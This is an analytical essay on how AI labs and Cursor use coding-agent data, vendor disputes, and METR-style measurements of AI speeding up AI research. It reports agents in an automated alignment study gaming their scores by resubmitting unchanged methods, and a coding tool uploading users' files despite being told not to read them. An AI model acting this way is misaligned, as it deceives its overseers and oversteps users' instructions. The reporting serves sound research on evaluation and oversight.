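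A company can also collect code it doesn't need. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own terminal tool, which had no connection to Cursor's editor, was uploading users' entire working folders. According to Huxiu, the uploads included secret keys and the full change history, and they continued even when the researcher told the model not to read any files. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test, the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI switched off the uploads and deleted the data. It remained unclear how long the company had stored the code and whether anyone had accessed it, so the incident is evidence that SpaceXAI collected too much code, but not that it trained on it.

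Cursor began hosting customers' code in August 2026 through a service called Origin. Hosting could make its training signal much better, because Cursor could see whether an edit is still there months later. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported that Cursor had switched the service on for paid plans without publishing terms for the data.

### Sessions that contain a rival's output

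A user's permission to train on a coding session is not always enough, because AI companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. Such training is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. It appeals to developers because a strong model's rollout demonstrates every step of a task.

This restriction matters for Cursor because it sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside its own. Suppose a programmer with Privacy Mode off asks Claude to fix the function `mean`. Claude makes it return 0, the programmer writes "raise an error, don't return 0", and Claude corrects the code. Apart from the programmer's two requests and original codebase, nearly everything in the log came from Claude, including the final code, so training on the whole transcript would be partly distillation.

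Developers can train a model on such a transcript but score only its predictions of the programmer's text, so the model reads what Claude wrote without learning to predict it. Whether a provider would accept this depends on the wording of its contract. It would be safer to keep only the request and the original codebase, and have Composer attempt the task from the beginning. But someone must still decide what counts as a correct fix, and the best evidence of that is the code the programmer accepted from Claude.

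Online RL largely avoids the problem because it uses only sessions with the current checkpoint of Cursor's model, Composer. It therefore learns nothing from sessions in which people choose another model. If users permit training on half of all sessions, and 40% of those run on Composer, online RL can use 20% of all sessions.

Session logs are harder to assess. For example, Cursor's description of the data behind Grok 4.5 does not make clear whose models the agents were running. In *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, the blogger onyxdigital asked both companies what the data contained. Large AI companies also negotiate private contracts with big customers, so a provider's public terms don't necessarily show what Cursor may do.

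### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final day, the longest notice its contract provided for. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

OpenAI based this judgment on two earlier disputes with Elon Musk's companies. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI, which SpaceX later absorbed, had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of doing the same, and it praised Cursor's team and product. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership,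 and it decided not to supply any future models in the meantime, including Astra, its next major release.

Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, responded that the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue, according to Euronext. Within hours, Anthropic announced plans to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition* quotes the Cursor chief executive's estimate that OpenAI's models accounted for roughly 5% of user traffic, so the immediate loss would have been small.

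The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access past 12 November without announcing a new end date, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds the GPT-6 family, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

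The dispute exposed a tension in Cursor's business. Programmers like being able to choose among several companies' models, and Cursor can learn from their choices which tasks its own model handles badly. But as Cursor's owner gets better at building models, Cursor's suppliers have more reason to fear letting the owner record what their models do.

### The investigation at Cursor

Cursor staff also investigated whether customers' confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Cursor engineers discovered the potential problem while developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, in the weeks before SpaceX launched it in August 2026.

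The fact that an investigation took place does not prove that any customer's data reached SpaceX, or that a model trained on it. To show a breach, investigators would have to trace particular files to SpaceX and establish that the customer's terms forbade the transfer. To show that a model had trained on the files, they would have to find them in the data used in a training run.

The timing matters because SpaceX had not yet completed the purchase. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) reports that xAI's general counsel had told staff in May to limit contact with Cursor employees to what the companies' technical partnership required. The partnership included training Grok 4.5 partly on Cursor's data, so some data was supposed to move between the companies. The sensitive issue was which customers the data came from and what they had agreed to.

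Grok Bot makes this harder for customers to judge. On its help page from late November, Cursor addresses whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on Grok Bot data, but doesn't answer yes or no. It says that Privacy Mode protects code in the editor, that Grok Bot has separate data flows, and that users should consult its other policies. Grok Bot can also copy files to a cloud computer, where how long they are stored depends on the type of account.

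### Research code inside and outside the laboratories

Because of these limits, wide use of a coding assistant does less to improve its ability to do AI research. A model would learn most about frontier research from sessions in which people write training code, diagnose failed runs and analyze the results. Much of that work happens inside companies that treat their code as a trade secret. If they use an outside assistant at all, they probably use business accounts that rule out training. An outside vendor would still see student projects, academic research and work on open-source machine learning tools, which involve some of the same skills but seldom at the scale of a frontier training run.

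A laboratory that uses its own agent faces neither limit. It owns both the code and the model that produced the output, so it can store whole sessions and follow an edit for months. It can also ask the researcher why a change was wrong. It may still have to exclude personal data or partners' code, but it doesn't need a customer's permission to train on its own engineers' sessions.

Its disadvantage is the small number of people. Suppose a laboratory divides 2,000 employees equally between two versions of an agent, and the outcomes of one person's sessions have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier calculation for Composer. However many sessions they run, each group of 1,000 provides at most as much information as 10,000 independent sessions. If 60% of edits persist, the smallest improvement the laboratory could reliably detect is about 3.3%, so it would probably miss a gain like Composer's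 2.28%. Giving every employee both versions in random order would help, because the laboratory could then compare each person's results under the two versions.

Small gains of that kind matter to a company that sells an assistant to millions of people. A laboratory trying to automate its research wants larger changes, such as an agent that can finish an experiment it previously could not. A few hundred well-documented sessions may be enough to find out what is stopping the agent. Cursor now has access to both kinds of evidence, since its owner trains frontier models and its customers still write ordinary software.

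## How AI laboratories use their own coding agents

Using its own coding agent can help a laboratory build its next model by saving staff time, revealing failures that guide the next training run, and supplying parts of the training, such as practice tasks and the models that grade attempts at them. Suppose a researcher asks the agent to fix `mean`, a function that crashes whenever an experiment returns no results. If the agent needs two minutes and the researcher would have needed twenty, the laboratory saves eighteen minutes. If the agent's fix makes the function return 0 and that false zero distorts a graph, the engineers can write an exercise that targets the fault. The agent can also build a hundred similar exercises and grade the next model's attempts at them.

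The next model can learn from a coding agent's failures and from the training material the agent produces. Failures that staff notice are deployment experience, while the exercises the agent writes and the grades it gives provide experience in simulation. If the agent only saves a researcher time, no model learns from it. None of this requires online RL. Engineers can collect failures for months and use them in a single training run, without releasing a new checkpoint every few hours.

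### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions to debug the model's training run, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

In most of OpenAI's examples, the agent saved staff time. Researchers had it track patterns during training, propose fixes and build applications that showed how the new model behaved differently from older ones. Engineers used it to find bugs in how the harness presented information to the model, and to work out why the system rarely reused earlier computations. During the launch, the agent adjusted the number of processors as traffic rose and fell.

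One example from OpenAI comes closer to learning from users. While a limited group was testing the model, a researcher wanted to know how much work it completed per turn. The model wrote simple text-pattern searches to count clarifying questions, positive and negative replies, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that the agent asked fewer clarifying questions. Cursor turns similar signals into rewards, but at OpenAI a person received them and could decide what to change. Pattern searches make obvious mistakes, such as counting "thanks, but it still crashes" as a positive reply, and OpenAI does not mention checking the counts by hand.

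OpenAI did not estimate how much time the agent saved. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 13.3 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but only 0.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. These gains don't measure how much the agent helped, because nobody knows what the same team would have achieved without it.

### Cursor's outer and inner loops

In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Lee Robinson, who works on model behavior at Cursor, described the company's process for improving its models as two loops. In the outer loop, Cursor releases a model and gathers ratings, comments, A/B test results and complaints from its own engineers, who use the models all day. Staff turn this feedback into better tests and harder training tasks. In the inner loop, they train the model on those tasks and test each new checkpoint. Robinson expects the largest speedups to come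 from the inner loop, presumably because the outer loop has to wait for people to use the product.

Cursor finds some failures through its own work that it would not find in its customers' sessions. In one type of test, the model receives the server logs, Slack discussions and internal documents from a real incident at a company and must reach the same diagnosis or fix as the engineers. A company can easily build such a test from its own incident because it has all the records. Robinson said that many models are still bad at these investigations. Robinson also said that Cursor keeps its own codebase out of training so that it can use the code for test tasks, a rule the company accidentally broke with Grok 4.5.

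Cursor also uses agents to run its research. A dedicated team automates launching, reviewing and monitoring training runs. Everyone on the machine learning team has a fleet of agents and can train models directly from Slack. Some researchers leave their agents to write difficult training problems or new tests on their own. If the infrastructure fails, an agent can message or page the researcher, so that a run doesn't sit idle for six hours before anyone notices. If a run used 10,000 processors, six idle hours would waste 60,000 processor-hours, so an agent that monitors runs can save hardware time as well as staff time.

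In the clearest case of a model supplying parts for its successor's training, Cursor derives smaller models from Composer 2.5, including judges, which grade work in tests, and reward models, which score attempts during training. Robinson argued that a smarter top model improves all of these derivatives, and therefore every later training run. But a judge may miss the same errors as the model it came from. If Composer 2.5 accepts 0 as the average of an empty list, its judge will probably approve a fix that returns 0, and the next model will learn to favor that fix. Strict tests and corrections from people are especially useful here because they don't depend on the old model's judgments.

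To create training environments for Grok 4.5, engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. People therefore still decided what the model should practice and what counted as success. Cursor estimates that some of the environments would have taken teams of hundreds of engineers months to build. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Cursor would never have assigned hundreds of engineers to the job. Without agents, it would have built fewer or simpler environments, and the real benefit is how much better Grok 4.5 is than it would have been if trained on those.

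### Anthropic's figures for code and output

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. This share does not measure speed. If an engineer still merges 100 lines a day but Claude now writes 80 of them, the share is 80% and output has not changed.

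An Anthropic article reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the article gives the baseline as 2021–2025. The two comparisons cannot both be exact, because output per person was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged 1.5 times the old level, eight times the five-year average would be 8.8 times the 2024 level. This discrepancy is minor compared with the difficulty of interpreting lines of code as a measure of productivity. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

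Anthropic also measures how often its agent succeeds. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These records can guide training, because the other 24% show where the agent still needs help. But staff who trust the agent more may check its work less, which would reduce corrections even if the work were no better.

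Anthropic reports that, with coding now faster, human review limits how quickly it can merge changes. It has added an automated Claude reviewer. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, so the net saving in engineers' time is unclear.

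### From lines of code to research output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. Kwa's simplest model assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and discussing results. If coding agents speed up only the code, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

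U = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. It would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding and 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

How well extra code can substitute for other work matters much less. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so they must have become very fast at it to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, they code 23 times as fast, spend 17% of their time on it and produce 2.75 times as much research. If code is a good substitute, they code about five times as fast, spend 83% of their time on it and produce 2.9 times as much research. Anthropic could help settle which case is closer to the truth by publishing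 how its researchers divide their time.

All these calculations assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI-written code may use more lines for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial of programmers, completed changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when developers could use AI. Dividing by a central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. After this adjustment, research output grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 in a more detailed model where agents speed up unimportant code more than important code.

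Agents also let people write, with little effort, code that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. In a more useful example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But if Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, the fixes were worth less than that to the company.

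Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion. Even if the estimate is right, research speeds up by less, because it also needs hardware for experiments. In Kwa's formula, the pace of research is proportional to the product of labor raised to the power 0.55 and computation raised to the power 0.45. With the same hardware, 2.5 times as much labor makes research about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, labor would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5.

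### Self-reports and controlled trials

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work that was worth doing only because the agent made it easy. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

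The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a literal interpretation, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. Redwood would expect powerful AI much sooner if this were true.

METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in February to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". People's estimates of their own productivity are therefore poor evidence of either fast or slow progress.

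Self-reports tend to overstate productivity gains partly because people often think about speed rather than value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees, who knew about its earlier findings on overestimation, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

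Those earlier findings came from a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

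The result is out of date because the agents of 2026 are far more capable. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results that METR (2026) published in February, where a negative number means that AI saved time.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
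| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken literally, an 18% saving makes a developer 1.22 times as fast, far less than the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. But both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI shortens nine of them by half an hour each and the tenth by nine hours, it saves 13.5% of the total time. If the developer doesn't submit the tenth task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%.

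METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but some of its other measurements probably err in the opposite direction. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates suggested that AI reduced the time needed by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound, partly because people give agents tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

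A laboratory could run a better trial on its own staff by giving a new internal model to a random half of its engineers for a few weeks while the rest kept the previous one. This would measure only the gain from one model to the next. But few engineers would now agree to work without AI, and they would have less reason to refuse this trial or to withhold tasks from it.

### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

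METR's most recent study measured how quickly the models improved rather than how fast people work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

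METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

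METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The index is much stronger evidence than a count of lines of code, because extra code that contributes nothing to the models does not raise it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only software has accelerated, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Software progress in turn comes from both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and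 the hardware for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to increase ninefold (three squared).

The same calculation gives very different answers across METR's range of estimates. It assumes here that AI labor caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software progress | Required labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
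| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra estimates that the measured pace requires about ten times as much labor, because improvements become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. This similar figure only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because self-reports have often been too high and a small change in the measured pace greatly changes the required labor.

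The index is also limited mostly to tasks with clear answers, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Scores of finished models also can't separate the three effects of internal use. The pace could double because agents save researchers' time, because they build better exercises, or because staff find more of the models' faults. Only the last two would mean that the models are learning more from experience, so METR's result is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research but little evidence of how much real use contributes.

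### What outsiders can check

People outside the laboratories can test released models and compare their scores over time, but they can't recount Anthropic's merged lines of code, see the answers to its polls or test its unreleased models. The estimate depends heavily on those unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public models' scores, but that the internal models' scores rule out this explanation.

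Evaluators with inside access can see more than they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and that METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the case, including why it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

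The review of an earlier report shows why such access is still useful. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it reaches twice the earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

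METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that between March and June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information on how the companies used them. This work did not give the public a figure for Google's internal use that can be compared with Anthropic's.

Two laboratories have since made longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators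 to delay publication.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that a laboratory should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. How far waiting sets a laboratory back depends on how much the new model would speed up its work. Suppose a laboratory now progresses at twice its pace before AI, and the new model would raise that to three times. A 90-day wait would then lose it about 30 days of progress at the faster pace.

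Such a rule would need to define precisely what counts as helping to build a model. If it stopped engineers from coding with the new model but allowed a judge derived from that model to grade training runs, the new model would still shape its successor. Enforcing the rule would require records of which model wrote the code, built the exercises and assigned the rewards. Embedded evaluators could inspect those records, but nobody could reconstruct them from the finished model's test scores.

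## Whether skill in software engineering carries over to AI research

The gains laboratories report from their own agents are clearest in programming, which is only part of building a better model. The argument's third premise is that AI research needs the skill a coding assistant gains from use. This premise combines two claims. The first is that a model that programs well helps with research, and the second is that customers' coding sessions teach a model to do research. The first could be true without the second, because a model might learn to program entirely from prepared exercises. In that case, a laboratory without customers could automate its research just as quickly, as long as it had the money.

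### Five kinds of research work

AI research involves writing code, running and fixing experiments, optimizing a measurable quantity, interpreting results and choosing what to try. The table shows how much practice ordinary coding sessions provide in each of these, and how soon anyone finds out whether the work was good.

| Kind of work | Practice in ordinary coding sessions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
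| Writing code | Plenty | Within minutes, from tests and the user |
| Running and repairing experiments | Much debugging, but seldom of large training runs | Quick for a crash, slow for a hidden fault |
| Optimizing a measurable quantity | Occasional work on speed or cost | Within minutes, from a timer or score |
| Interpreting results | Some data analysis | Often none, because users may accept a wrong explanation |
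| Choosing what to try | Very little at the scale of research | After months, and only for the option chosen |

A coding agent's practice at fixing bugs carries over almost directly to fixing bugs in research code. Suppose a customer's web form rejects phone numbers that contain spaces. The agent has to find the faulty check among hundreds of files, reproduce the problem, change a line and make sure nothing else breaks. The customer tries the form a minute later and knows whether it works. The agent would follow the same steps to fix a researcher's data-loading script that drops every document with an unusual character.

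Repairing a crashed training run also resembles ordinary debugging. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

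A bug can harm a training run without crashing it. If the bug feeds the model the same data twice, the run may finish normally but produce a slightly worse model. Web programmers face hidden faults too, such as the false zero from `mean`, but they can usually check a suspicion by running the program again. Checking whether a bug harmed a large training run may mean repeating the run, and customers' sessions give a model almost no practice at deciding when that is worth the cost.

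A company can train a model to write faster GPU kernels without customer feedback. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and one that multiplies matrices may run billions of times while a model trains. A new version is better if it gives the same answers in less time, such as 8 microseconds instead of 10. A timer and a comparison of outputs are enough to compute the reward, so the company can create as many exercises as it likes.

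Choosing between research directions is at the other extreme. Suppose a laboratory has enough processors to test either cleaner training data or a new network design, and picks the data. Three months later its model has improved, but nobody knows whether the new design would have helped more. A team that makes one such choice each quarter gets four outcomes a year, whereas Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Online RL could hardly use those four outcomes, because at one release every five hours, Cursor would have released more than 400 newer checkpoints by the time the checkpoint's advice produced a result.

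Researchers call the skill behind such decisions research taste. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste (picking the problem) and tactical taste (deciding how to approach it). Coding sessions exercise tactical taste on a small scale, for example when an agent decides which suspected cause of a bug to check first. They usually don't exercise strategic taste, because the customer has already picked the problem.

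### Research tasks with a score

Models are now very good at research tasks that a computer can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the time horizons of public models on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now reach 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

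The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length, although few people attempt each task and some fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

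Horizons also appear to be much shorter on the laboratories' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Even programming skill carries over only partly from tests to real work, because real work is messier.

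Anthropic's optimization test shows how quickly models have improved at a task with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that a real training run would become 52 times as fast. Comparisons among the models and with the human are more informative because all of them started from the same code.

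Agents can also invent and test methods for reaching a fixed goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the result so the others could build on it.

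On each safety test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. If a method achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving results on only some of the tests. The best-scoring method for each behavior also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

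For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, and luck raises the highest of so many scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still appear about 2.6 points better than it was.

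Some agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which were resubmissions of this kind. None of the methods the paper reports came from the cheating attempts.

The same approach worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. People still decided which behaviors to correct and how to measure them.

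### Interpreting results and picking the next experiment

Investigating a failed run largely means making small decisions about what to check next. Anthropic tested how well models make such decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track, showed various models only the work up to each detour, and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

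Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice in 51% of them and Mythos Preview in 64%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of all research decisions were bad and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the
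 first kind and 20% of the second would beat the researcher about 31% of the time. The 20% figure also suggests that the judge did not simply prefer suggestions from other Claude models.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a broader test that separates the design of experiments from programming. The model under test proposed experiments and read the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran all the code, so a model that programs better gained no direct advantage. The eight tasks included selecting training data and training small language models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a graphics processor common in AI research. The human baseline was the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits.

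Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computation a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert takes 40 processor-hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models now catch up with the expert much sooner than they used to. Their progress beyond the expert's result has been much slower, with the quality of their final results doubling only every 14.6 months.

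The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 was weak at interpreting results. It rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If scores vary by 2 points by chance, a researcher who accepts every 1-point gain will often build on a change that did nothing.

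The models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, which left the models to decide for themselves what counted as progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never worked without the scoring method, so they might have done worse too. Real research usually resembles this harder variation, because researchers have to invent their own measures.

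None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts' submissions also contained no new components. Of these, 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications, so the tasks do not show that people are more inventive than the models. The tasks may reward careful combination more than invention, as much of AI research does.

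### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

*TasteVal* starts from a problem someone else has picked. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton test the earlier decision of whether a research proposal is worth pursuing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least 2 points apart.

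Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leading models at long tasks.

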